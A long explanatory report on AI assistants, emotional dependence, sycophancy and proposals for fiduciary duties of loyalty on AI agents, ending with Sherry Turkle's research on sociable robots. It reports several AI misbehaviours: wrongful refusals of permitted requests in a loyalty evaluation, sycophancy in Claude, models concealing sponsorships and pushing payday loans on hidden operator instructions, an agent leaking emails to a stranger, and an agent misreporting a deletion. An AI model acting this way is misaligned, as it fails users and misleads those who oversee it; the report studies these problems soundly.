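# AI That Serves the Person Who Uses It: Augmentation, Replacement and the Evidence on Dependence

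## What it means for AI to serve a person, and what counts as dependence

AI chatbots are programs that answer typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Some are general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people use for everything from recipes to computer code. Others are AI companions, such as Replika and Character.AI, which companies offer, or people mainly use, as a friend, partner or confidant. A loose group of researchers, lawyers and developers wants both kinds to serve the user's interests and to strengthen the user's abilities and relationships rather than replace them. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, objects that a machine can only perform care and never feel it. She warns that people are instead coming to depend on AI in unhealthy ways, above all emotionally, and policymakers in the European Union have raised the same concern.

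### An email and the quarrel behind it

Suppose a colleague has presented a woman's work as his own, and she asks ChatGPT to draft a reply to his last message that is firm without being rude. The draft is good. Before sending it, she adds that this is the third time he has done this and that they used to be friends. ChatGPT responds sympathetically and asks about the friendship. She answers, and an hour later she is still chatting and hasn't sent the email.

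Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, describe almost this case. They argue that emotional support from AI typically starts during some other task, rather than with a lonely person looking for a companion. Part of their evidence is an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom had begun with something practical. This evidence is limited because people join such a community after a relationship has formed, so it can't show how often people ask AI for an email and go no further.

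Augmentation is AI use that leaves a person more able to do or have something, including when the AI is absent. If she notices why the assistant's draft works (for example, it states what happened before it complains) and writes the next awkward message better on her own, the assistant has augmented her. If she sends the draft unread and hands over every awkward message from then on, that is replacement, because the system takes over the task and she exercises the ability less. The draft could be identical in both cases.

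The same two outcomes are possible with the quarrel. An hour of talking might leave her calmer and clearer, and she might speak to the colleague in the morning. Or it might replace that conversation, or a call she would otherwise have made to her sister. Researchers call the second outcome displacement, meaning the loss of time or closeness with other people because of time spent with an AI. It is much harder to observe than a lost skill, because it depends on what she would have done otherwise, and at that time of night she might have called nobody. Anthropic, which makes Claude, faced this problem in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). In its sample, 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned other sources of support, such as family, friends or professionals, but the transcripts could not show whom they would have asked without Claude.

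### Sixty years of "augmentation"

The idea is much older than chatbots. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider logged his working hours and reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He wanted computers to do that part while people set the goals and judged the results. Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart published *Augmenting Human Intellect*, which defined augmenting as raising a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. Engelbart analyzed the person together with their tools, language, methods and training. By that standard, someone who was helpless without the machine could still count as augmented, so the requirement that the gain remain when the AI is unavailable is stricter than Engelbart's.

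Later writers have not agreed on what "augmentation" and "replacement" mean. For *In Search of Clarity* (2024), Alfieri, De Sanctis and colleagues searched a large database for papers since 2019 on AI that augments or replaces humans. They found 511 and narrowed them to 24 that discuss the concepts seriously. Those 24 share no definition of either word. One defines replacement as people no longer engaging in a task at all. Another describes augmentation as extending human faculties "in some way", which excludes very little. Some uses of AI fit neither word well. For example, a virtual-reality museum visit replaces an experience but does not automate a task.

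Most of the 24 papers favour augmentation and are critical of replacement, yet they repeatedly give favourable examples of replacement. One is Bestic, a device that lets people with disabilities feed themselves. It takes over a carer's task and leaves its user no more able to eat without it than before, so it counts as replacement under the stricter definition, though it is plainly a good thing. Alfieri and colleagues conclude that neither augmentation nor replacement is good or bad in itself, and that one has to ask who benefits. That seems right, so calling an AI system a replacement does not settle whether it serves the person.

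### Wants, interests and engagement

At eleven at night the woman wants to hear that she is right. Her interests, meaning what is good for her on reflection and over time, probably include getting credit for her work, staying on workable terms with the colleague and going to bed. The company can measure her engagement by minutes spent, messages sent and return visits. An hour of sympathy gives her what she wants and increases engagement, but it may do nothing for her interests. If the product instead gave her one draft, a remark that the colleague might remember things differently, and a suggestion to reread the draft in the morning, that might serve her interests best, but her measured engagement would be lower.

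What a person wants, what is good for them and what generates engagement often coincide, as when someone returns daily to an AI because it explains statistics well. But a count of visits or messages doesn't show whether the use is good for the person. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users send 50% more messages a day than at the start and have doubled the number of distinct tasks they have tried. OpenAI presents this as people finding more uses for the product. That may well be right, but people would also send more messages if they had stopped writing their own emails and were asking ChatGPT to do it.

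The opposite danger is that a company decides what is good for its users and overrides what they ask for. "On reflection" has to mean the woman's own reflection. Lawyers and trustees face this tension under a duty of loyalty, the legal duty to put a client's interests before their own, and some scholars want AI agents to owe the same duty.

### Why the conversation drifts

Companies first train a language model to predict text and then train it on human approval. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers to the same message and pick the better one. A second model learns from those choices to score any answer roughly as a rater would, and the company adjusts the chatbot until its answers score higher. This step made chatbots much more useful and polite. But a rater sees an answer only briefly and never learns how the advice turned out, so the method measures something close to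 what a person wants in the moment. If raters even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the scoring model learns that preference and the training reinforces it.

One result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users more than the facts warrant. Anthropic measured it in about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, hold its position when challenged and keep praise in proportion. It flagged 9% of all the conversations as sycophantic, and 25% of those about relationships. A common pattern was for Claude to agree that the other party was in the wrong when it had only the user's account, which is also all an assistant has when it hears about the colleague. The rate of sycophancy was 18% where users pushed back and 9%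 where they did not.

Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship dilemmas based on these patterns. Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of its predecessor on relationship guidance, though Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the drop came from that training. Another Claude model graded the responses, and humans checked only a small subset. Still, the result suggests that companies can reduce sycophancy when they choose to measure it.

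A language model does not carry one chat over into the next, so the product stores notes or past messages and gives the model the relevant ones when a new conversation begins. This helps the woman, who does not have to explain the whole history again next week, and it also makes the assistant feel like someone who knows her. Shi and colleagues cite research in which such personalisation increases attachment, and they want regulators to cap memory in emotionally supportive conversations.

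AI is also always available, whereas friends may be asleep, at work or tired of the subject, and confiding in them risks embarrassment. In an early-2026 survey of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, many respondents said that AI is always there and does not judge, according to The Express Tribune's *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows*. This helps someone in distress at 3 a.m., who has few alternatives, but it also sets a standard of availability and patience that friends can't meet.

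The existence of these features is better established than the amount of harm they do. *AI Chatbots* (2026), by JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, lists sycophancy among the design features associated with emotional harm, but finds little scientific evidence so far of a causal link across the population.

### From reliance to dependence

Reliance is counting on a system for something, and it may be sensible or not. Relying on a spelling checker is fine, and relying on ChatGPT for a first draft may be too. Dependence is reliance that a person finds hard to give up, or that has weakened the alternatives to it. Either can be true without the other. A woman who relies on an AI for company might be able to stop easily, even though her sister has got out of the habit of calling her. Emotional dependence is dependence on an AI for comfort, company or a sense of worth.

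Most studies measure emotional dependence with a questionnaire. Respondents rate how much they agree with statements about needing or missing the AI, and the researchers combine the answers into a score. A single survey question is a rougher measure. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, asked Americans who use AI for social, emotional or entertainment purposes how they would feel if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters. Of these respondents, 24% would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. But people also miss things that are good for them, so these answers reflect how much people value the AI as well as how much they depend on it. One respondent in five had asked an AI whether their use of AI was healthy or dependent.

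In the same centre's poll of chatbot users, 39% said they were growing overly dependent on the bots for answers, which is dependence for thinking rather than comfort (Rainie and Anderson, *Human Purpose in Peril*, 2026). People may underestimate their dependence because a lost skill is hard to notice while the tool is working, and some of the 39% may overestimate theirs because they feel guilty. Survey results also depend on who answers. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) warns that the 4,076 ChatGPT users it surveyed chose whether to take part.

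Behaviour is the second kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a search of real conversations for signs of emotional reliance, the company's term for exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. This is close to emotional dependence as defined above. The search found possible signs of heightened attachment in about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and 0.15% of 900 million is about 1.35 million people.

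The estimate is fragile because the pattern is so rare, as OpenAI itself says. At 0.15%, 15 of every 10,000 users would show it. A hypothetical detector that caught all 15 and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would produce about 100 false alarms, so roughly seven in eight flags would be mistakes. The estimate can also miss people, because chat logs contain only what users type, and someone who has stopped seeing friends may never mention it.

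The third approach is to take the AI away and test what the person can do, ideally against a comparison group that never had it. This gives the most convincing evidence available about skills, because it doesn't rely on people judging their own abilities, but friendship can't be tested in a comparable way. The test also doesn't show whether a lost skill was worth keeping or would come back with practice.

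### How many people use AI for emotional support

In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five had used them for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Other surveys have found much higher rates. In one study, nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health, as had almost half of those in severe psychological distress (Gawel, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, 2026).

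Much of the gap comes from different denominators. Pew's 10% is a share of all adults, only about half of whom use chatbots, so it amounts to roughly a fifth of users. The rest comes mostly from how the questions were worded. The Elon survey's headline figure, 27% of adult internet users, includes people who used AI only for amusement. Gallup asked more than 16,000 young people around the world, and 33% said they had an AI companion, as Gault reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). In the same survey, around 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so for most of those with an AI companion, it can't be their only close tie.

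Emotional use makes up a small share of conversations with general-purpose assistants. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations through July 2025. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, according to *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, a post by one of the co-authors. Shi and colleagues put emotional support at about 3% of interactions on ChatGPT and Claude. Anthropic's 6% figure covers all personal guidance, much of it about careers and money. These shares are compatible with the surveys, since a person can send fifty messages about work and one about a divorce. They may also be too low, because a classifier that labels each conversation by its main topic could easily label the woman's hour "writing".

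The proportions look very different on companion apps, though the evidence is thin. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an earlier study with the same title as the Elon survey, questioned 1,131 Character.AI users and collected 4,664 chat sessions from 237 of them. Shimabukuro (2026) cites what is probably the same research in a blog post written with AI help. According to the post, fewer than 12% of users named companionship as their main reason for using the app, yet more than 80% of the donated conversations involved seeking emotional or social support. If those second-hand figures hold up, we should also be cautious about every survey above that relies on people to name their own reasons.

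But companion apps reach far fewer people than general assistants. In the Elon survey, 83% of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. Emotional use also varies widely among an assistant's users. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that the vast majority of the conversations studied contained no signs of empathy, affection or support, but that emotionally expressive exchanges made up a large part of use for a small group of heavy voice-mode users.

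## Proposals for AI agents that owe loyalty to their users

Lawyers, doctors and trustees are fiduciaries, which means they owe a duty of loyalty to the people they serve. Greenwood compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for *Loyal Agent Evals* (2026) and found that none of the companies accepted such a duty. Their terms mostly warn users about errors and limit the companies' liability.

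The gap matters more when the product is an AI agent, a system that takes a goal and carries out the steps itself, such as comparing shops, filling in forms and paying. The user sees less of what happens, and the agent can spend money. Several proposals would create a duty of loyalty to the user. They differ over whether the agent or the company behind it would owe the duty, and over whether the duty would cover a chatbot that only talks.

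### Who would owe what

The idea began with personal data. The Yale law professor Jack Balkin introduced the "information fiduciary" in 2014 and developed it in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015), where he argued that a company can take on special duties because of its relationship with the people whose information it holds. With Jonathan Zittrain, he compared online platforms to doctors and lawyers, who may not use a client's secrets against them. The duty would fall on companies and mainly concern what they did with data.

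In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones plain and puts the user first. The maker of a loyal assistant would remove any payment that depends on what the assistant recommends, and would let users or auditors inspect what the system optimises. Aguirre and colleagues had Siri and Alexa in mind, and they doubted that market pressure alone would produce loyal versions, because consumers tend to choose speed and low prices.

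In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) addressed people who build AI for organisations that are already fiduciaries. These designers have to establish whose interests the system serves and what those interests are, and then design for loyalty and care.

By 2026 the proposals had become much more specific about agents. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, put the duty on two kinds of company: the developer that trains the model and the deployer that offers the agent to the public. Putting it on the software would achieve nothing, since software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. They also think courts are unlikely to extend existing agency law to these companies, so Congress would have to legislate. The companies would have to:

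- disclose referral fees and other commercial ties that could influence the agent;
- keep the agent from steering users to the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests;
- use the data only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else;
- get the user's explicit approval before certain high-stakes actions, for instance in financial services.

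On June 29, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). It would give users of online platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers the right to appoint an outside agent to shop, post or change settings for them. The agent could not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or depart from the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to keep records that the user can see, and it could not use the data for advertising. No contract or consent form could waive these duties. The company offering the agent would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and each affected user would count as a separate violation when fines are calculated.

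Warner introduced the bill in the Senate on July 21 as S. 5051. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it went to the Commerce Committee, and its duties are much like the draft's. The firm points out that the bill does not settle who pays when an agent misunderstands an instruction, for example by booking a far more expensive hotel than the user expected.

Neither the bill nor the Stanford proposal would cover the woman's hour of talk about her colleague. The bill applies to agents that act for a user on a large platform, and the Stanford proposal applies only where an agent acts with delegated authority. The philosopher Benjamin Lange makes the fullest argument for extending the duty to conversation in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026). He argues that a developer becomes a fiduciary through what it leads users to expect. It designs an assistant to seem attentive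 and concerned for the user, users rely on that over months, and the developer keeps control of how the assistant behaves. Companion apps meet this test most clearly, but a general-purpose assistant also meets it if someone has used it for months and trusted it with personal details. Lange derives moral duties that companies should build into their organisation, and leaves individual legal claims aside.

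### Three washing machines

Suppose a man asks a shopping agent to buy him a washing machine, and it finds three. Each machine is worth *u* dollars to him after subtracting its price, and its seller pays the agent's company a commission of *c* dollars. The agent buys the machine with the highest *u* + *kc*. The weight *k* is the most value to the man, in dollars, that the agent will give up for each extra dollar of commission, so at *k* = 0.2 it will give up as much as 20 cents.

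| *k* | Machine A (*u* = 60, *c* = 0) | Machine B (*u* = 58, *c* = 20) | Machine C (*u* = 45, *c* = 60) | The agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 58 | 45 | A |
| 0.05 | 60 | 59 | 48 | A |
| 0.2 | 60 | 62 | 57 | B |
| 0.4 | 60 | 66 | 69 | C |

Machine A is best for him. The agent switches to B once *k* passes 0.1, because *k* times B's extra $20 in commission then exceeds the $2 of value he loses. Above 0.325 it buys C, which gives him $15 less value than A and earns the company $60.

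At *k* = 0.05 the agent still makes the right choice, but a seller can change that by paying more. The maker of B could win the sale by raising its commission from $20 to just over $40, and the maker of C could win it by paying a little over $300. For any *k* above zero, a large enough commission buys the recommendation. Loyalty in this example therefore means setting *k* to 0, so that the choice never depends on who pays.

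The man would probably never notice a loss of $2. If a million people made the same purchase at *k* = 0.2, they would lose $2 million of value in total and the company would collect $20 million. A $2 loss is too small to sue over, which is one reason Genasci Smith and colleagues think private lawsuits could not enforce the duty without a regulator.

A user can't tell from a disclosed commission whether it influenced the agent's choice. Suppose an agent recommends machine B to a man because B earns a commission, although machine A is better. The agent could add, "We may earn a commission on this purchase," but that sentence would be just as true if B were the best machine and the agent had ignored the commission. To tell the two cases apart, the man would need to compare B with A, which the agent has already discarded. If he has let it buy without asking, he may not even see B until it arrives.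 Aguirre and colleagues add that companies tend to bury such notices in the terms of use, and that where the law prevents this, the notices become so common that people click them away.

Genasci Smith and colleagues examine Amazon's shopping agent as a real case. In April 2025 Amazon introduced "Buy for Me", which can buy products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. In May 2026 it made this part of "Alexa for Shopping", which uses a customer's shopping history, preferences and audio data to recommend products and buy them. The agent is convenient and gives shoppers more choice, but Amazon also has reasons to keep them in its app, collect data on what they buy elsewhere and favour its advertisers. Amazon does not tell shoppers how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against others, or whether profit margins and advertising relationships affect the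 recommendations. In terms of the example, nobody outside Amazon knows *k*, and customers have no way to find out. The brief contains no evidence that the agent steers anyone.

### When the commission is the user's time

Lange sets out three ways for fiduciaries to deal with a conflict of interest. They should eliminate the conflict if they can. If they can't, they should neutralise it by keeping it from affecting their judgment, and if that fails too, they must stop the activity. In the example, refusing commissions eliminates the conflict by setting *c* to zero, while taking them but keeping them out of the scoring neutralises it by setting *k* to zero. Neutralising a conflict is suspect in fiduciary law because clients can't check whether it has been done. A trustee breaches the duty by investing a client's money in a venture that the trustee profits from, even if the investment does well.

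Another solution is to make *c* the same for every machine. If the company earns $5 whichever one he buys, *kc* adds the same amount to each score and the ranking doesn't change. Aguirre and colleagues recommend business models where the company earns money from people using the assistant, regardless of what it recommends. A subscription would work, or the assistant could come free with a phone. They acknowledge that loyal assistants might then go mainly to people who can pay for them.

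A subscription solves the washing machine problem, but it creates an incentive that matters more for dependence, because the company earns money for as long as the customer keeps subscribing. Suppose the options are three replies to the woman at eleven at night, and *c* is the effect of each reply on the chance that she renews. A reply that sends her to bed might have the highest *u* and the lowest *c*. The arithmetic is the same as before, except that no seller pays a commission, so there is none to disclose.

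Lange argues that this too is a conflict of interest, and that it breaches loyalty even if no one is harmed. In Lange's view, companies may use feedback that tracks real benefit to users. User satisfaction tracks users' interests imperfectly, so relying on it is at first a failure of competence. It becomes disloyal if the company knows where the measure goes wrong and doesn't fix it because that would reduce engagement. Using measures tied to retention or revenue is the actual conflict of interest. Lange would separate the teams responsible for engagement from those who design training and evaluation, and have outside reviewers check the results.

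Such a separation might be hard to achieve. A financial adviser's commission is distinct from the advice, but a company can train engagement into the model itself, so nobody could find *k* and set it to zero. Even a perfect separation wouldn't remove all flattery. A model that learns from human approval can become sycophantic at a company with no interest in keeping anyone online, because its estimate of *u* is wrong.

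Lange's duty of care also applies to dependence. Someone reading their own chats one at a time may not notice a change over several months that the company could see in its data. In Lange's view, the company therefore has a duty to look for such changes, and choosing not to know is a breach. OpenAI's search for signs of emotional reliance would partly meet this duty. Lange concedes that a company has to watch its users more closely to detect these patterns, which gives it more power over them.

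### How well do current agents keep to their duties?

Greenwood's evaluation, written for the Loyal Agents Initiative at Stanford, sets aside the question of what the law already requires. A company can promise specific behaviour in a contract, and outsiders can then test whether it does what it promised. Greenwood notes that firms selling software to lawyers often accept limited duties of this kind, because client communications could otherwise lose their confidentiality.

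Greenwood gave a model a written contract listing its duties and a file of limits, such as a maximum of $200 per purchase and a short list of approved shops. The model responded to 47 invented requests, 40 from consumers and 7 from businesses, and a second model compared each response with a description of what a faithful agent would do. The second model passed 33 of the 40 consumer responses and all 7 business ones.

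All seven failures were wrongful refusals. When asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, the model replied that it could only make transactions with certain vendors. It refused to recommend a restaurant for the same reason, although the limits applied only to purchases. Greenwood's explanation is that a prompt full of cautious language about duties makes a model decline whenever it is unsure. An agent that refused every request would avoid conflicts of interest but be useless. The model was GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model far behind current ones, so its refusal rate may be a poor guide to agents today.

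The evaluation provides even less evidence about loyalty in the narrow sense. Only three of the 47 scenarios counted as tests of whether a commission influenced the agent. The agent passed all three, but one pass was for a television search in which the response never clearly disclosed any affiliate relationship. In another scenario, the agent was supposed to disclose a referral fee from a maker of project management software, but it refused the request. An earlier version of the scoring program recorded a pass because it had detected no payment. Greenwood has since corrected the program, which now marks the commission test as not applicable there. A better test, which would come close to measuring *k*, would send the same request hundreds of times while moving the commission from one product to another, and count how often the recommendation moved with it.

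A model that follows a contract written on the user's behalf may also follow a company's instructions to act against the user. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites a 2026 study by Wu and others of 23 language models in commercial settings. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. They also promoted payday loans when given hidden instructions to do so by the operator. So a good score under a loyal contract shows that a model can behave loyally, but not how it will behave under a company's instructions.

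Cheong and colleagues use "Agent" in the legal sense, to mean someone who is authorised to act for a principal and owes duties in return. They argue that AI systems can't yet fill this role, partly because the model treats everything it reads as possible instructions and can't reliably tell its user from a stranger. In one case they describe, an AI agent handed over 124 emails containing bank details and medical records because someone other than its owner had said the matter was urgent. An agent must also report honestly on what it has done, but another system told a researcher it had deleted certain names that were still in its working memory. It had removed them from one file and treated the task as complete.

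They also point out that human agents stay loyal partly because they could lose money, reputation or their freedom, and none of this applies to software. These are good reasons not to treat the AI itself as the fiduciary, which Genasci Smith and colleagues don't propose. The companies can be sued and fined, but one may train the model, another host it and a third write its instructions. Without detailed logs, it is very hard to show which of them caused a bad purchase. The bill's requirement to keep records would help, though Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that anyone can yet produce a reliable account of why an agent did what it did.

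### A second AI that watches the first

All these schemes need the company that sells the assistant to cooperate or a regulator to compel it. Another approach is to get loyalty from a third party. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern has used the name "guardian angels" for a version of the personal AI that works wholly for its user. The new Allodial Foundation, together with the Future of Life Foundation, is trying to build something narrower, a monitoring layer that would read a person's conversations with whichever assistant they already use. It would warn them when something seems wrong and let them decide what to do. It might flag flattery, a conflict of interest, overconfidence, a probable fabrication, or a conversation so long that the model's performance is likely to suffer. The central technical question is how to detect these problems during a conversation. It is still open, and Allodial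 has offered grants of $50,000 for research on it.

The monitor is attractive because its maker earns nothing from a longer conversation or a more expensive washing machine. After forty minutes, it might tell the woman that the assistant has agreed with everything she said about her colleague and has heard only her side. The monitor can detect this from the text, but it usually can't detect a commission that way. With access only to the conversation, it would find the recommendation for machine B but nothing about machine A, so it would have to search the shops itself, which would make it a second shopping agent. The right of access in Warner's bill would make this easier on large platforms.

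False alarms could lead people to ignore the warnings, as they do cookie notices. The monitor also reads everything the person types, including during personal crises, so its maker would need to be at least as trustworthy as the assistant's. No evidence so far shows whether people act differently when one program warns them that another is flattering them.

### Shareholders and advertisers

The best-known criticism of information fiduciaries is Khan and Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors of an American corporation already owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its shareholders. If the corporation makes most of its money from targeted advertising, its shareholders gain when it collects more data and holds people's attention for longer, but its users often lose. Directors who had to be loyal to both shareholders and users would face a conflict in almost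 every decision.

Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that in healthcare and finance, duties to patients and clients already exist alongside duties to shareholders and sometimes override them. This seems right as a matter of law, since directors can't break a statute just because it would be profitable. The economic problem is harder. A hospital can be loyal to its patients and still charge for treatment, but a shopping agent funded by commissions on the products it steers people towards would need another source of income. Aguirre and colleagues accept this and say that loyal AI requires a different business model. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties in Warner's bill to push companies towards subscriptions and flat fees.

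Khan and Pozen also fear that the fiduciary label encourages complacency about the power of large platforms and displaces stronger regulation. A company might accept a vague duty of loyalty, advertise it and change little. Lange responds by limiting the duty to extended relationships with AI assistants, and presents it as an addition to regulation and competition policy. The complaint applies less to Warner's bill than to Balkin's original idea, because the bill would also force large platforms to admit competing agents, so someone who distrusted Amazon's agent could use another one on its platform.

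### Loyalty at someone else's expense

An agent that serves only its user's interests may treat everyone else badly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a man who accidentally books two dinners for the same evening, one with his wife for their twentieth anniversary and one with a visiting secretary-general. His AI solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues answer that the man would not want this, and that a loyal assistant should reflect his manners and values as well as his schedule. They would also require every assistant to give other people's interests some minimum weight.

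This works for decent people. Aguirre and colleagues would also build some hard ethical limits into advanced assistants, but they admit that none of this would stop users who don't care whom they hurt. They expect new laws and social norms to develop in response. Cheong and colleagues warn that an agent that ignored its developer's safety rules to serve its user could be dangerous. Human fiduciaries work under limits too. A lawyer can't lie to the court for a client, and a human agent has no duty to follow unlawful instructions. So an agent with "undivided" loyalty must not serve its maker's commercial interests at the user's expense, but it must still take other people into account. In the email quarrel, a loyal assistant could help the woman claim credit for her work and still decline to invent an accusation against her colleague.

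### Who decides what is good for the user

In the example, *u* was given, but in practice the agent has to estimate it. Suppose an agent with *k* = 0 thinks machine B is worth $61 to the man when it is really worth $58. It buys B, as the disloyal agent did at *k* = 0.2. Goodman points out that an honest mistake about what a consumer wants may be hard to distinguish from self-dealing, and a company accused of steering could always claim it had made such a mistake.

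Aguirre and colleagues would ideally have the assistant learn a user's values from the user's own choices. That may be good enough for choosing a washing machine, but an agent that learned from the woman's choices at eleven at night would give her an hour of sympathy every evening. Goodman cites the legal scholars Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher, who worry that a shopping agent trained on past purchases becomes "a machine for freezing the self". People revise what they want partly by looking around and hesitating.

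If the company decides instead, it can override what users ask for. Warner's draft bars an agent from acting against the user's directions or in a way that causes reasonably foreseeable harm. Suppose a man with gambling debts tells his agent to put $500 into a betting account. Following the order might well breach the rule on harm. Declining is safer for the company, because the draft restricts what an agent does with an account much more than what it fails to do. The man couldn't waive the rule. Many people would welcome this result for gambling, but the same reasoning could apply to a risky investment or a fourth takeaway in a week. Greenwood's seven refusals came from a model that had only been given a list of duties, and companies afraid of fines per user would also have good reason to refuse.

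Lange's partial answer is that a company should have to justify a change to its assistant more fully when it makes the change because of its own view of what is good for users. Where possible, it should also let users choose a different setting. The woman could then decide, while calm, that she wants the assistant to stop her after twenty minutes, and change her mind later. For now, companies mostly settle such questions in their own written rules for their assistants.

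Even an agent that gets *u* right and has *k* = 0 might leave its user less capable. Goodman notes that shopping exercises judgment, because a buyer has to weigh price against quality and ethics, and that people would give up this exercise even with the most faithful agent. In the terms used here, loyalty is compatible with replacement. Aguirre and colleagues hoped that loyal assistants would help people develop their own skills, but they will do so only if someone counts keeping an ability as part of *u*. Few people would ask for that when they need a washing machine quickly, and most would be right not to. The stakes are higher if they stop practising how to write a difficult email or talk to the colleague involved.

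## Sherry Turkle's studies of people and sociable machines

Sherry Turkle would object to an AI as a friend even if it met every duty of loyalty in these proposals. The duties concern how an assistant treats the user, but she objects because she thinks no chatbot cares what happens to the user, however well it behaves.

Turkle holds a joint doctorate in sociology and personality psychology and is a licensed clinical psychologist, according to Harvard's programme on science, technology and society (STS). She told Kane, DelViscio and colleagues in *What happens when AI becomes your friend?* that she has spent four decades on how computers change the way people think about themselves. As an ethnographer, she watches people interact with a machine in their own surroundings and talks to them about it. This method is good for discovering reactions that nobody would have thought to put in a questionnaire,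 but it doesn't reliably show how common they are.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the chatbot ELIZA at MIT in the 1960s. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. It searched each message for keywords, applied a rule attached to the keyword, and often rephrased the user's words as a reply. In an example from Gleick's *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, a user typed "I have no children" and ELIZA answered "You say you have no children". Weizenbaum's secretary knew how the program worked but still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

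Turkle taught courses with Weizenbaum at MIT in the 1970s. In *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (2007), she reports that his students were eager to chat with ELIZA and some wanted to be alone with it. She also quotes a graduate student who said she would trade her boyfriend for a "sophisticated Japanese robot" if it acted in a caring way. These are remarks and recollections from around one university, not a study with a sample.

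Weizenbaum thought it immoral for people to confide in ELIZA, a program that understood nothing. Turkle was less worried at the time. Users could see how simple the program was, so she regarded it as a kind of interactive diary. She thought the students trusted ELIZA because they didn't trust the people who would have understood them. She later decided that she might have underestimated their connection with it, and that some of them may simply have been happy to talk to a machine.

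### Furbies, Kismet and Cog

In 1997 Turkle began field research on machines designed to seem to have feelings and needs. The first was the Tamagotchi, a virtual creature that lived on a tiny screen and died if its owner neglected it. She then studied 30 children of elementary school age who took home a Furby, a furry robot that starts out speaking "Furbish" and gradually switches to English. Most became attached to their Furby and believed they had taught it English. When the toys began to break, most children refused a replacement and wanted their own Furby "cured".

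Turkle argues that robot dolls changed how children relate to toys. A teddy bear is passive, so the child has to imagine what it wants, whereas a robot doll cries or says "Hug me!" She calls the first kind of relationship projection and the second engagement. Adults project onto passive objects too. Cooperman (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy*, mentions having named every car she ever drove.

In 2001 Turkle and colleagues introduced 60 children, aged 5 to 13, to two robots at MIT. Kismet was a robotic head that responded to faces and tones of voice, and Cog was a humanoid that could follow people's movements and imitate them. The children hugged and kissed the robots and tried to teach them. One made clay treats for Kismet, and another promised to protect it "against all evil".

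The researchers also tried to undo the effect. Cog's principal developer, Brian Scassellati, spent about half an hour showing each of 30 children how the robot tracked eyes and copied gestures, and the long list of instructions behind it scrolling up a screen. Within minutes the children were competing for Cog's attention again.

This may be Turkle's most useful experiment, because many people hope that users will be safe as long as they know they are talking to a program. The children's half-hour lesson from the robot's developer was far more thorough than a notice above a chat window. But the children may have been playing. A child can feed a doll while knowing that it doesn't eat, and to an observer this looks the same as believing that it does.

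### Paro in the nursing home

Turkle and three colleagues then studied residents of nursing homes in Massachusetts. Some had My Real Baby, a robot doll whose states changed with the care it received. Jonathan, 74, wished his were a bit smarter, because he would rather discuss his problems with a robot than with a person who might criticise him. Andy, also 74, thought his doll looked like his ex-wife. Seeing its face in the morning made him feel "like somebody is watching over me".

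Others met Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal that responds to touch and turns towards voices. Ruth, who was 72, was depressed because her son had broken off contact. She decided that Paro was depressed too, stroked it and told it that life was hard. Turkle thought Ruth was comforting herself by comforting the robot.

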